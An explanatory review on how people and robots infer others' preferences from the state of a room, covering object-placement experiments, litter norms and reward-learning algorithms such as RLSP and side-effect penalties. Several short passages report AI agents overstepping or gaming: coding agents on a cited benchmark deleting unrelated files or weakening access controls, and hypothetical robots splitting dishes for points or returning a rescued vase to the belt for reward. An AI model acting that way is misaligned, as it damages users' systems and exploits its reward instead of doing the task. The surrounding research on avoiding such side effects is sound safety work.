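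Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction. A puppet choosing independently among the rods that worked would match the child one time in ten with the round hole, where all ten rods worked, and every time with the star, where only one did. After seeing a match, an observer who started at even odds and assumed that a copier always matches should be 91% confident of copying with the round hole and 50% confident with the star. The children's answers differed less than that, as one would expect if some were guessing or judging by looks. Hurwitz, Brady and Schachner model the same reasoning formally in *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning*, and Pesowski and colleagues report that such models best predict adults' judgements on similar tasks.

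*Reading the room* comes closest to studying how people infer preferences from a room. A toy on a high shelf may be a favourite that its owner keeps away from a little brother, or one that nobody plays with. To tell which, an observer has to consider where the toy is and who else lives there. In one experiment, 72 children between five and ten saw toys in high or low places, in homes with or without other children who might take them, and inferred what the owners liked. In another, 72 children between four and seven predicted where an owner would put a toy. Six- and seven-year-olds combined the two kinds of information in both tasks, as adults did. Four- and five-year-olds combined them only when predicting. Children apparently understand how rivals and preferences affect where people put things before they can infer preferences from where things are.

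### Why a broom can close a doorway

People sometimes leave objects in place because they expect others to reason about them. A notebook on a library table reserves a seat, and in Boston a plastic chair reserves a parking space that someone has cleared of snow. Anybody could move the chair in seconds. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, set out to explain how such a weak obstacle can work.

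Lopez-Brau describes a person looking for the way out of a building who finds two doors, one with a broom leaning diagonally across it. Somebody must have put the broom there, but it makes the door only slightly more awkward to use. If they had needed to stop people by force, they would have used something heavier. They probably expected people who saw the broom to understand that they didn't want the door used, and to respect that.

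The model has two characters, whom we can call the owner and the visitor. They are never there at the same time. A visitor who sees the objects only as obstacles chooses the action a with the highest utility in the scene s:

U(a) = R(a) − C(a, s)

Here R is the visitor's own reward and C the effort of getting past whatever is in the way. A visitor who also thinks about the owner adds a term:

U(a) = R(a) − C(a, s) + φ × P(the owner wants a | the change to the scene)

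The number φ measures how much the visitor cares about what the owner wants. It is zero for a visitor who doesn't care and negative for one who enjoys defying the owner. The visitor estimates the probability by considering which wishes would have made moving the objects worth the owner's effort, as in the naive utility calculus. The owner weighs the chance that the visitor will do what the owner wants against the effort of moving the objects.

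Suppose a visitor likes door B better than door A by 3 units, but the owner wants them to use A. Each boulder in front of B takes 1 unit of effort to place and 1 to get past. If the visitor treats boulders only as obstacles, one boulder still leaves B ahead by 2, and the owner needs four to make A the better choice. Now suppose the visitor also gives weight φ = 10 to doing what the owner wants, and one boulder makes them 90% sure that the owner wants them to use A. Door A is then worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and door B is worth 3 − 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. One boulder is enough, so an owner who foresees this can avoid moving the other three. In the published simulations, owners who expected visitors to treat boulders only as obstacles added more as the visitor's liking for B grew, while those who expected visitors to infer their wishes placed just one.

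### Testing the account

In the first experiment, 80 adults in the United States looked at 27 maps of farms where a farmer had put one, two or three boulders in front of some pomegranate trees before leaving. Half were told that passing hikers would think the boulders were natural. These participants inferred that the more boulders the farmer used, the more he or she expected hikers to like pomegranates. The other half were told that hikers would know the farmer had put the boulders there. They inferred from a single boulder that the farmer expected hikers to be cooperative, and from three that the farmer expected them to want the fruit badly and be less considerate.

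The model's predictions correlated with these judgements at 0.97, and at 0.98 in a repetition. A version that ignored the trouble the boulders caused hikers reached only 0.29. A version that ignored the farmer's effort still reached 0.91, so people seem to have relied mainly on how much the boulders inconvenienced hikers. The maps varied only the number of boulders and the distance to the trees, with three values of each, which makes the high correlations less impressive. The instructions had also explained what the farmer wanted and what hikers would know. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow this reasoning when the situation is explained to them, but it doesn't show that they reason this way when they find a broom across a door.

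The later experiments gave people less help by using objects that nobody normally uses as a sign, such as a plant, a hat, a pile of books and a fishbowl hanging from a tack. In one experiment, 80 adults saw two doorways, one with the object in the middle and the other with the object beside it, and chose the doorway where they thought someone was trying to tell them something. About 73% chose the one with the object in the middle. Other participants judged what the object meant, and the table gives the percentage who thought it meant they should keep out.

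| Participants and objects | Object in the doorway | Object beside the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| 160 US adults, ordinary objects | 88% | 60% |
| 133 Tsimane' adults, ordinary objects | 86% | 30% |
| 60 US adults, traffic cones, construction tape and barrier posts | 100% | 93% |

The Tsimane' are farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon, with less exposure to markets and industry than people in the United States. Their answers make it unlikely that the inference depends on growing up with airport barriers. The 30% and the 60% are not quite comparable, because the Tsimane' were thinking about a friend's house, where a visitor normally expects to be welcome. The position of traffic cones hardly mattered, because people already know what a cone means and don't need to infer it from the inconvenience.

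In a last experiment on how an object might acquire such a meaning, 160 adults saw an object in a doorway and judged what a named person meant by it. They then saw another door with only a picture hanging on it, which didn't block the way. When the picture showed the same object, 68% thought they should avoid the door, compared with 44% when it showed a different object. One encounter was apparently enough for some people to treat the object as that person's sign for "keep out". The experimenters had told all the participants that their first interpretation was correct, which must have helped, and nobody knows how long the new meaning would last.

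A simpler explanation fits the doorway experiments fairly well. People have met many ropes, gates and closed doors, and may have learned that an object in the way means "stay out", without thinking about anybody's wishes. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger checked that the results were not merely due to some arrangements looking more unusual than others. In the farm experiment, however, people interpreted one boulder and three boulders differently, and drew different conclusions depending on what the hikers knew. A learned rule about objects in the way does not easily explain these results, but participants had more help in this experiment than in the others.

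The model also assumes that somebody put the object there on purpose. An object that got there by accident, such as a football that rolled in front of a door or a dropped wallet, doesn't deter people. The same reasoning should apply to invitations, where someone makes an action slightly easier. Lopez-Brau mentions an office door left ajar and an open box of cupcakes. All these signals depend on goodwill, so an owner who expects thieves buys a lock instead.

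### What people infer about local rules from litter

Someone who puts a broom across a door is expressing a wish. Many people shape the condition of a street or a car park, most of them without intending to communicate anything, but newcomers may use it to judge how people behave there. Social psychologists call what most people do the *descriptive norm*, and what most people approve of the *injunctive norm*.

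Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital car park and recorded whether returning drivers threw them on the ground. The researchers had either cleaned the car park or covered it with litter. Each driver passed a stranger working for the researchers, who either dropped a handbill or walked by without dropping one. In the littered car park, 32% of drivers littered when the stranger had only walked by, and 54% when the stranger had littered. In the clean car park, 14% littered when the stranger had only walked by, and 6% when the stranger had littered.

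Seeing a stranger drop a handbill increased littering in the littered car park but reduced it in the clean one, from 14% to 6%. Simple imitation would have increased it in both. Cialdini and colleagues argue that the stranger drew attention to the state of the floor, and so to what people usually did there. The increase is good evidence that the surroundings matter, but the decrease amounts to only a few drivers. A follow-up in an amusement park had similar results. Visitors littered somewhat less on a path with one piece of litter than on a spotless one, and far more on a path with eight pieces.

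In *The Spreading of Disorder*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) tested whether evidence that people have broken one rule makes others more likely to break a different one. In the Dutch city of Groningen, they attached flyers to the handlebars of bicycles parked in an alley with a sign forbidding graffiti. When the wall was clean, 33% of the cyclists dropped the flyer, compared with 69% when it was covered in graffiti. In another experiment, an envelope visibly containing a five-euro note stuck out of a letterbox. Of the passers-by, 13% stole it when the surroundings were clean, 27% when there was graffiti on the letterbox and 25% when there was litter around it.

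These effects are large, but there are reasons to be careful with them. A wall is either clean or painted, so the two groups of cyclists came at different times, and anyone recording their behaviour could see whether the wall was painted. Wicherts and Bakker (2014) criticised field experiments by Keizer's group for weak methods and poor statistics. Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, Social Capital, and Norm Violation*, ran three field experiments and again found that disorder led to further violations, but only where little was at stake. The effect therefore seems to be real for flyers and small sums, but it does not support the claim that graffiti leads people into serious crime.

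We also don't know what the cyclists inferred. They may have concluded that people there don't mind litter, or they may have thought that nobody would catch them, which is the explanation Keuschnigg and Wolbring favour. Somebody who hates litter may still drop a flyer where one more makes no difference. All these experiments recorded what people did, and several beliefs would have led to the same behaviour.

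Litter is poor evidence of what local people want. If a thousand people use a path every day and 2% of them drop something, there will be twenty new pieces by evening, even though 98% dropped nothing. A clean path is more informative, since it means that either almost nobody litters or somebody takes the trouble to pick it up.

### How accurate are judgements from rooms?

Most of the experiments so far compare people's judgements with a model or record how they behave. *A Room With a Cue* (Gosling, Ko and colleagues, 2002) instead tested whether people judge real occupants accurately. Observers walked through 94 strangers' offices and 83 strangers' bedrooms and rated each occupant's personality. The researchers correlated these ratings with a combination of the occupants' self-descriptions and descriptions by people who knew them well. A correlation of 0 would mean that the rooms had not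 helped.

| Trait | Offices | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to new experience | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Emotional stability | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | −0.04 | 0.20 |

Observers judged openness very well from bedrooms, but a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people. Part of the accuracy came from stereotypes. Observers could often guess an occupant's sex or race from the room, and some of the stereotypes they then applied happened to be correct. The resulting judgements count as accurate in the table, but the same stereotypes would mislead observers about anyone who doesn't fit them.

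People know that others will see their rooms, and Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that they display objects at home and at work to show who they are. Gosling and colleagues distinguish these displays from the traces of everyday behaviour. A framed concert poster may show how its owner would like others to see them, whereas a stack of worn-out running shoes is evidence that they run. A display can still be honest, since someone who wants visitors to know about their taste in music usually has that taste. But it takes little effort to put up, so under the naive utility calculus it is weaker evidence than the shoes.

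The differences between the traits can be explained by the traces each one leaves. People who are interested in new things fill their rooms with varied books, records and souvenirs, and tidiness is visible at a glance. People mostly show kindness in conversation, which leaves few traces in a room. Observers may judge people less accurately from offices than from bedrooms because employers choose the furniture and colleagues share the space. Personality is only indirectly related to what someone wants. A visitor who correctly judges that the occupant is conscientious still doesn't know whether the papers on the floor are rubbish or the carefully sorted chapters of a book.

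## Can a learning agent infer a reward function from a single state?

A robot vacuuming a room with papers on the floor has to determine whether they are rubbish, which its owner may not have thought to specify. Shah and colleagues designed an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), that infers this missing information from a single observed state of the room. It computes the reward weights under which someone living there would most probably have left the room in that state.

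### What instructions leave out

A reinforcement learning agent is indifferent to anything its reward function omits. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot waiter that earns 1 point for every dish it serves. Later points count for less, so the robot has an incentive to rush without taking care. It might track oil over the furniture, knock over a cabinet of wine, bring empty plates to the table, or split one dish into several to earn more points. The designer could penalize each of these, but people easily overlook wishes that are already satisfied.

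*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) connects this difficulty with the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons about actions needs to know what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, which is a much longer list. Painting a door changes its colour but not its position, its lock or the furniture behind it. Similarly, the designer of a reward function has to account for everything the agent should leave alone.

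Current AI agents have this problem too. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents (language models that run commands on a computer) also delete unrelated files or weaken access controls while completing a harmless task. It calls this "harmful success" and warns that users who see the task finished may not notice the damage.

A common suggestion is that a robot should change as little as possible. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain that this seems sensible because people have already arranged their homes to suit themselves, so most changes would make the homes worse and doing nothing is often one of the robot's better options. But this argument only applies to places that somebody has been looking after, and only while those places stay as they are. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a car on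 a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. A pan on a lit hob is a similar case in the home. And people buy household robots because they want some things changed.

RLSP keeps the argument but drops the rule, and uses the arrangement as evidence of which changes the residents would mind.

### The person in the model

Shah and colleagues call the resident Alice. She acts for T steps, from time −T until time 0, when the robot arrives and observes the state s₀. Her reward has the form r(s) = θ · f(s). The robot knows the rest of the Markov decision process but not the weights θ.

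Alice is softmax-rational and plans ahead. Three formulas define her behaviour:

Q_t(s, a) = θ · f(s) + the expected value of V_{t+1} in the next state

V_t(s) = ln of the sum, over every action a, of exp(Q_t(s, a))

P(a | s, t) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Q is the value of taking action a now and acting sensibly afterwards. V, the value of being in state s, is a softened maximum of the Q values. If one action is far better than the rest, V is close to that action's Q. If two actions are equally good, V is higher than either one's Q by ln 2, about 0.69, so this Alice acts as if having more good options were worth something in itself. The formulas have no separate β for how reliably she chooses. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so a large weight can mean either that Alice cares a lot or that she rarely makes mistakes.

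This model of behaviour comes from *maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. As *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the general principle is to choose the most random distribution consistent with the data, which avoids assuming anything the data don't support. "Causal" means that each choice depends only on what the person could have known when making it. For example, Alice's choice of route today can't depend on whether something she can't foresee will fall across it tomorrow.

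The model also assumes that Alice was competent from the first step. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that inverse reinforcement learning generally assumes a person who acts nearly optimally, which is a serious limitation when the person is still learning. Somebody teaching themselves to cook will leave burnt pans they never wanted. The paper proves that some methods can still learn a learner's preferences under certain conditions, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. But its observer watches the learner over time, whereas RLSP has only a single state to work from, such as the kitchen with the burnt pans.

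### From one state to a set of weights

If the robot had seen everything Alice did, it could calculate the probability of her whole trajectory by multiplying the probability of her starting state, of each action she chose and of each result that followed. It has seen only s₀, so it needs the sum over possible pasts, with reward weights in place of goals:

P(s₀ | θ) = the sum, over every past ending in s₀, of P(past | θ)

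The crumb model compared only a few goals, but θ can take infinitely many values, so RLSP can't try them all. Instead, it uses *gradient ascent* to look for the weights that maximize ln P(s₀ | θ). The program starts with some set of weights, works out which small change would most increase the probability of the observed state, makes that change and repeats.

The direction of the change is the gradient. For a complete trajectory in a world without chance, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning gives a simple one:

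gradient for a trajectory = features along the trajectory − features expected under the current weights

If Alice stepped on the carpet four times and the current weights predict two, the carpet weight should go up. Once the weights predict what she did, the difference between predicted and observed behavior is zero and the search stops.

RLSP doesn't know the trajectory, so it averages over the possible ones:

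gradient for s₀ = the sum, over every past, of P(past | s₀, θ) × gradient for that past

Pasts in which Alice behaved sensibly under the current weights count for much more in the average than pasts in which she wandered about for no reason. Changing the weights changes which pasts look sensible, so the program has to recalculate the average at every step.

Chance makes the gradient for a single past slightly more complicated. Suppose Alice carried a vase across a wet floor and happened not to slip. The unbroken vase is partly luck, and the robot shouldn't conclude from the luck that she was careful. Shah and colleagues therefore derive an exact gradient:

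gradient for a past = the sum, over its time steps, of [f(s_t) + expected F_{t+1} after the chosen action − F_t(s_t)]

F_t(s) is the expected total of the features from time t to time 0, starting in state s. The bracket compares the features expected given Alice's action with those expected under the current weights before she chose, so it reflects her choice regardless of the actual outcome. Earlier work used an approximation that relies on good and bad luck cancelling out over many demonstrations, which can't happen with a single state.

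There are still too many possible pasts to consider one by one. With five possible moves at each step, Alice has about 9.8 million sequences of ten steps and about 95 trillion of twenty. RLSP avoids listing them by using *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller, overlapping ones. Two pasts that reach the same state at the same time have the same possible continuations, so the program needs only one summary for both.

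It first works backwards from time 0 to calculate Alice's choice probabilities and the expected features F. Then it works forwards from time −T and stores two numbers for each state at each time (strictly, the second is a list with one number per feature). One is the probability p_t(s) that Alice is there. The other, G_t(s), is a running total of the gradients of all the pasts that lead there, each multiplied by its probability. If g(s, a) is the bracket from the previous formula, the total grows like this:

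G_{t+1}(s′) = the sum, over every s and a, of P(s′ | s, a) × P(a | s, t) × [p_t(s) × g(s, a) + G_t(s)]

At the end, the gradient for the observed state is G₀(s₀) / p₀(s₀). In a deterministic world with 100 states, one forward pass takes about 5,000 small updates for ten steps and 10,000 for twenty. The work now grows in proportion to the length of the past. It also grows with the number of states, which is why the original method only suits small worlds and later versions replace the list of states with learned models.

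Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples many sets of weights in proportion to their probability, instead of finding the single best set. It was slower and noisier in early trials, so they didn't test it further. But the single best set leaves out useful information. A robot that has only that set can't tell whether a weight near zero means that the state is good evidence of Alice's indifference or no evidence at all.

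### Alice and the vase

Suppose Alice has crossed a room five times, each time by one of two equally long routes, one of which breaks a vase. If the robot knows this and finds the vase intact, it can conclude that she must have taken the safe route all five times.

If she is indifferent to the vase, she takes each route half the time, and the vase survives all five crossings with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If breaking it carries a one-off penalty of 3 and she makes a new softmax choice at each crossing, she takes the safe route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953, and the vase survives with probability 0.953⁵, or about 0.78. An intact vase is therefore about 25 times as likely under the penalty as under indifference. If she wanted the vase broken, with a reward of 3 for breaking it, it would survive about one time in four million.

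Only one possible past is consistent with the intact vase, so the weighted average has a single term. If Alice were indifferent, she would choose the dangerous route an average of 2.5 times in five crossings, but she chose it 0 times. The gradient is the difference between these two numbers, so it is 2.5 in the direction of a penalty. With a penalty of 3, the expected number is only 0.24, and the gradient is close to zero.

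The intact vase keeps getting more probable as the penalty rises, however. Its probability is 0.9998 with a penalty of 10 and slightly higher with a penalty of 100. Without a constraint, the search would make the penalty infinite. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a *Gaussian prior*, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero that makes large weights improbable before the robot has observed anything. In this example, a prior with a standard deviation of 1 leads to a penalty of about 1.2, and one with a standard deviation of 2 leads to about 2.1. The intact vase is good evidence that Alice wants it whole, but the inferred strength of her preference depends partly on the standard deviation the programmer chose.

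The example treats each crossing as a separate choice, whereas the Alice in RLSP looks ahead. Five crossings allow 32 sequences of routes, and 31 of them break the vase. If she is penalised only once, the vase survives with probability 1/(1 + 31e⁻³), or about 0.39. She is less careful than before because breaking the vase leaves both routes free for all the remaining crossings, and those extra options have value in the model. But RLSP attaches rewards to states, so a broken vase is normally penalised at every step. If she loses 3 after each crossing that leaves the vase broken, breaking it on the first one brings a total penalty of 15, and the vase survives with probability 0.95. The evidence for a penalty is about 13 to 1 if it applies once and 30 to 1 if it applies at every step.

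Adding a third route shows the effect of averaging over possible pasts. Suppose one route breaks the vase, another crosses a carpet and the third crosses bare boards. An intact vase is now consistent with 32 pasts, in which Alice crosses the carpet between zero and five times. If the search starts by assuming that Alice is indifferent, the average over these pasts is 2.5 carpet crossings, but an indifferent Alice would be expected to make only 1.7 because she would also use the route that breaks the vase. The first step of the search therefore raises the carpet weight too, although the room contains no evidence that she likes carpets.

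Jeon and colleagues propose a different formula, which treats the state as if Alice had chosen it directly from all possible states. It scores each state by the average reward of the pasts that lead to it. A state then has the same mathematical form as a demonstration or a correction, so a robot can easily combine them. But the formula gives an indifferent Alice an equal chance of choosing every state. If the vase can only be intact or broken, that chance is one half, however often she has crossed the room, so an intact vase can favour a penalty over indifference by at most 2 to 1. The original sum over pasts is better here because it accounts for the fact that a careless person would probably have broken the vase by now.

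### Four small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in *gridworlds*, simple simulated environments made of squares. For each gridworld, they wrote a true reward, which measured success, and a stated reward, which usually left out something Alice cared about. They also told the robot where Alice had started, which a robot in a real home would seldom know. The robot then acted on a weighted sum of the stated reward and the reward it had inferred.

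They compared this with three other approaches. The first follows the stated reward alone. The second also penalises the robot whenever any feature differs from its value in s₀. The third, *relative reachability*, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. It comes from the first version of Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper.

In the first world, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot sees an unbroken vase in a room Alice has walked through. RLSP inferred a negative weight for broken vases and a small positive one for standing on carpet, because the paths Alice could have taken to her own door mostly crossed carpets. The robot walked around the vase.

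The second world adds a toy train that moves along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. This tests whether the robot can distinguish the effects of people's actions from changes that happen without them. RLSP inferred negative weights for broken trains and broken vases, but no weight for any particular position of the train, because a preference about its position did not help explain the state. The robot reached the door without breaking anything.

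In the third world, the stated reward is zero everywhere, so the robot has no instructions. The world has three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. RLSP inferred that she likes apples in the basket and dislikes them on the trees. It also inferred, wrongly, that she slightly likes carrying them. The robot started picking apples. Shah and colleagues are not sure that this is desirable, because a robot might do a job it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

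In the fourth world, a toy train stops after ten steps unless somebody gives it a new battery, and used batteries are never replaced. There were two spare batteries when Alice started. Now there is one, and the train is running. The stated reward covers both the running train and the purple door in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train to run and that she doesn't want batteries, because either preference would explain why one is missing. In both versions, the robot picked up the remaining battery, waited at the purple door and left the door only to deliver the battery to the train.

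| World | Stated reward alone | Penalty for any deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |

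In a fifth world, the vase stood so far from Alice's usual path that RLSP learned almost nothing about it, and the robot broke it.

These results show that the idea can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it would. Shah and colleagues designed the worlds to demonstrate particular properties of the algorithm, and the hand-written features already picked out vases, trains and apples as the things that might matter. They also tuned the balance between the two rewards for every method, including the baselines, whereas somebody setting up a robot at home has no true reward to check that balance against.

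The mistaken dislike of batteries did no harm here because the only thing the robot could do with a battery was put it in the train. In a house with a dustbin, the same negative weight would give the robot a reason to throw the spare batteries away. Good behaviour in one environment is therefore only limited evidence that the robot has inferred the right preferences.

### Why penalties also block wanted changes

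The penalty for any deviation was meant to prevent damage, but in the toy train world it led the robot to break the train immediately. The train's position is one of the features, so its movement could incur a penalty. Breaking the train was the best way to keep the penalty down, because a broken train stays where it is.

Relative reachability avoids this by comparing the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, in which case the train would have moved anyway. For a current state s and a comparison state s′, the penalty is:

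d(s, s′) = the average, over every possible state x, of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(s, x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to x. In the version that Shah and colleagues tested, it is 1 if the robot can eventually get there and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room has two vases, which the robot can break but not mend. There are four combinations of whole and broken vases, and all four are reachable while both vases are whole. Once the robot has broken one vase, only two combinations remain reachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking the other raises it to 0.75. Older methods based only on whether the robot could return to its starting point would give the maximum penalty of 1 after the first vase was broken, so the robot would have no reason to spare the second.

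However, the formula penalizes making any state unreachable, whether or not anybody wanted that state. Putting the last battery in the train makes every state with a spare battery unreachable, so the robot is penalized much as it would be for breaking a vase. In the easy version of the battery world, the stated reward for a running train can outweigh a small penalty. In the hard version, nothing outweighs the penalty, so the robot leaves the battery alone and the train stops.

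Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that some irreversible changes are necessary, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. They proposed adjusting the penalty so that it is larger than the small gain from walking straight through a vase but smaller than the large reward for making an omelette. This works when the stated reward includes the omelette, but it can't help with a change that Alice wants but forgot to mention, because no reward then offsets the penalty. Shah and Krasheninnikov add that a robot with such a penalty might go out and buy coffee when asked for some, since making it would affect the water and the coffee machine.

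Krakovna and colleagues (2020) argue that reachability matters because a person may want the robot to do something else later, and it can't put flowers in a vase it has broken. Their method rewards the robot for keeping future tasks possible, and in deterministic environments it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. But it treats every possible final state as equally likely to be the next task, so a request for an intact vase is no more probable than a request for a broken one. The method still protects the vase, because an intact vase can be broken later but a broken one can't be restored. However, it can't represent that Alice would gladly exchange a spare battery for a running train. RLSP uses the state of her home to estimate which possibilities she cares about.

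Penalties have the advantage that they don't depend on anybody having been near the vase, and both of them protected the one far from Alice's path. They also don't need a theory of how she behaves. But the choice of comparison can create strange incentives. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. If the penalty compares each moment with a world in which the robot never did anything, a rescued vase counts as a deviation, because the vase in that world is broken. The robot's best plan is then to lift the vase off, collect the reward and put it back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by comparing the present with a world in which the robot skipped only its latest action.

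They also object to RLSP itself because, in their view, it uses the starting state as its point of comparison. They would therefore expect it to interfere when the world changes for reasons other than the robot's actions. Their example is a restaurant where a belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and a robot designed to keep everything as it was takes the dish away before the customer can eat it. The toy train partly answers this objection. RLSP infers weights from the starting state rather than simply penalising departures from it, and it put no weight on the train's position and let it run. But the moving train does no lasting harm to anything, while eating the sushi uses it up. Shah and colleagues did not test a world in which something disappears because somebody wants it to, so the objection still has some force.

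### Adding the inferred and stated rewards

Alice's inferred reward isn't a sensible set of instructions by itself. RLSP finds weights that explain why she ended up in s₀, so those weights usually make s₀ look very good, and a robot that followed them would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the stated reward:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ × θ_stated

The number λ sets how much the stated reward counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RLSP has inferred a weight of −1.2 for a broken vase, and the stated reward gives 1 point for each step the robot spends at the purple door. Walking through the vase gets the robot there two steps sooner, which adds 2λ to its total reward. If the vase then stays broken for ten steps, that subtracts 12. The robot goes around the vase as long as λ is below 6.

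λ can also be too small. Alice was on an errand of her own, and the inferred reward may include it. If she finished at a black door and RLSP has inferred a weight of 0.5 for standing there, the robot will prefer the purple door only if λ is above 0.5. Shah and colleagues suggest separating her errand ("go to the black door") from the conditions she wants to preserve ("don't break vases"), and adding only the conditions to the instruction. One way to separate them would be to observe places where several people live, because their errands differ but most of them want the vases whole. They leave this for future work.

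A second way of combining the rewards is to use the stated reward as the centre of the prior, which RLSP then adjusts to fit the state. Following Bayes' rule makes this method seem more principled than adding the rewards, but it assumes that Alice's own reward probably resembles her instruction, and people usually give an instruction because they want something to be different from how they left it. In tests, the two methods performed about equally well, with some evidence that addition was slightly more robust. Addition also works when the two rewards use different features.

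Neither method settles a real conflict between the instruction and the inferred reward. If Alice asks the robot to clean a room she has left messy for months, the instruction favours cleaning and the inferred reward favours the mess. The sum resolves the conflict according to λ, which does not depend on what Alice thinks. Shah and Krasheninnikov say that ideally the robot would notice the conflict and ask her.

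Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, look at this problem more generally. In their example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned the toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and keep giving in. A robot that infers one reward from what she says and another from what she eats will be confident in both, though at least one is wrong and it doesn't know which. Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources, as Bayes' rule would normally require, gives poor results because every possible reward is very improbable according to one source or the other.

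Another of their examples shows a different weakness of adding the rewards. An assistant has to book one of four flights for Alice: $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two or $9 for one. She says she wants the shortest, which gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest she prefers cheap flights, with weights of −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The sum is −10 for each, and an assistant that followed it would book the $2 flight without hesitation. That is neither what she asked for nor what she usually books, though it might be a reasonable compromise.

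Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to remain uncertain between the two sources and everything in between. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, considers behaviours between those the two rewards would produce, and infers which reward functions would fit them. Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, such as using soap on the dishes, the robot can go ahead without asking. But it has less protection when both sources are wrong in the same way. In a toy environment, the method balanced caution and usefulness well.

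A robot that remains uncertain can also be more careful with irreversible actions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would let it begin a plan that might have a large effect, but have it stop and find out more before any step that would rule out something Alice may want. The assistant can look up all four flights before it asks her which one to book, and a robot that isn't sure about the papers on the floor can vacuum the rest of the room first.

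## Does the method work beyond small grids?

RLSP stores running totals for every state its world can be in, so it only works where a computer can go through all of them. A kitchen with twenty objects, each in one of ten places, has 10²⁰ arrangements. Simulated robots are also difficult because their positions and speeds vary continuously. The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged running figure often used in tests, has a state of 17 numbers. Rounding each number to one of ten levels would be much too coarse for balancing and would still leave 10¹⁷ states. At a billion states per second, a computer would need about three years for one pass, and RLSP needs new passes every time it adjusts the weights.

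Simulating pasts forwards and keeping those that end in the observed state would fail here, as it did for the cart and pole. Lindner and Shah's Deep RLSP (2021) instead starts at the observed state and samples backwards, using neural networks to work out each step. Chandra and colleagues later also sampled backwards in their model of people.

### Backwards, then forwards again

Deep RLSP needs a simulator of the robot and recordings of the robot moving, usually at random. The gridworlds used handwritten features, but Deep RLSP gets its features from an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to turn each state into a short code and rebuild the state from it. The features are the 30 numbers in this code, and the reward is still their weighted sum, θ · f(s).

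The program then uses reinforcement learning on the current weights to train a policy, which represents how a softmax-rational person with those weights would act. Two more networks take turns to construct a possible past, one step at a time. The *inverse policy* takes a state and estimates which action led to it, and the *inverse dynamics* model takes that state and action and estimates the previous state. Training data are easy to get, because any recorded state, action and next state can be used as an example in reverse. The program has to keep retraining the inverse policy, since a person with different wishes would have reached the same state by different actions.

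To update the weights, the program simulates backwards for T steps from the observed state. From each of the earlier states it reaches, it simulates forwards for T steps with the current policy. It then compares the features along the two sets of paths:

change in θ ∝ average feature total of the backward paths − average feature total of the forward paths

Lindner and Shah used 200 paths for each estimate, and they use a vase to explain how backward and forward paths are compared. Suppose the vase is whole in the observed state, but the current weights reward breaking it. The backward paths all lead to a whole vase, so it is whole throughout them. The forward paths don't have to end in the observed state, so the policy breaks the vase. The difference between the two sets of paths lowers the reward for a broken vase.

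This version drops the exact algorithm's correction for luck, on the grounds that it takes a lot of computation and averages out to zero. However, luck doesn't cancel out with only one observed state. Dropping the correction does little harm in these tests because the simulated movements involve almost no chance, but it could matter in a home.

Deep RLSP also doesn't account for where the person started. Someone who sees Alice leaving San Francisco airport should infer a different flight if she set out from Tokyo than if she set out from New York, but the inverse networks learn from a mixture of recordings and can't make this distinction. In principle, the program could therefore infer that the person began in the observed state and did nothing, which would be useless, but Lindner and Shah did not see this happen. They also tried giving more weight to backward paths that ended near a known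 starting state, but this made little difference.

### Why a fixed set of features, and why short pasts

A neural network could learn the features and the reward together, which would remove the need for a separate autoencoder. Lindner and Shah argue that a single state contains too little information for this. The network could explain the observed state by giving it a reward of 1 and every other state 0, but a robot with that reward would have no reason to prefer a kitchen with one cup out of place to a kitchen on fire.

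Fixing the features first prevents this, because changing one weight then affects the reward of many states. But the autoencoder learns how states vary, which may be mostly unrelated to what people care about. In the gridworlds, for example, nothing marks a door's location as important. Lindner and Shah therefore went back to the hand-written features for those tests.

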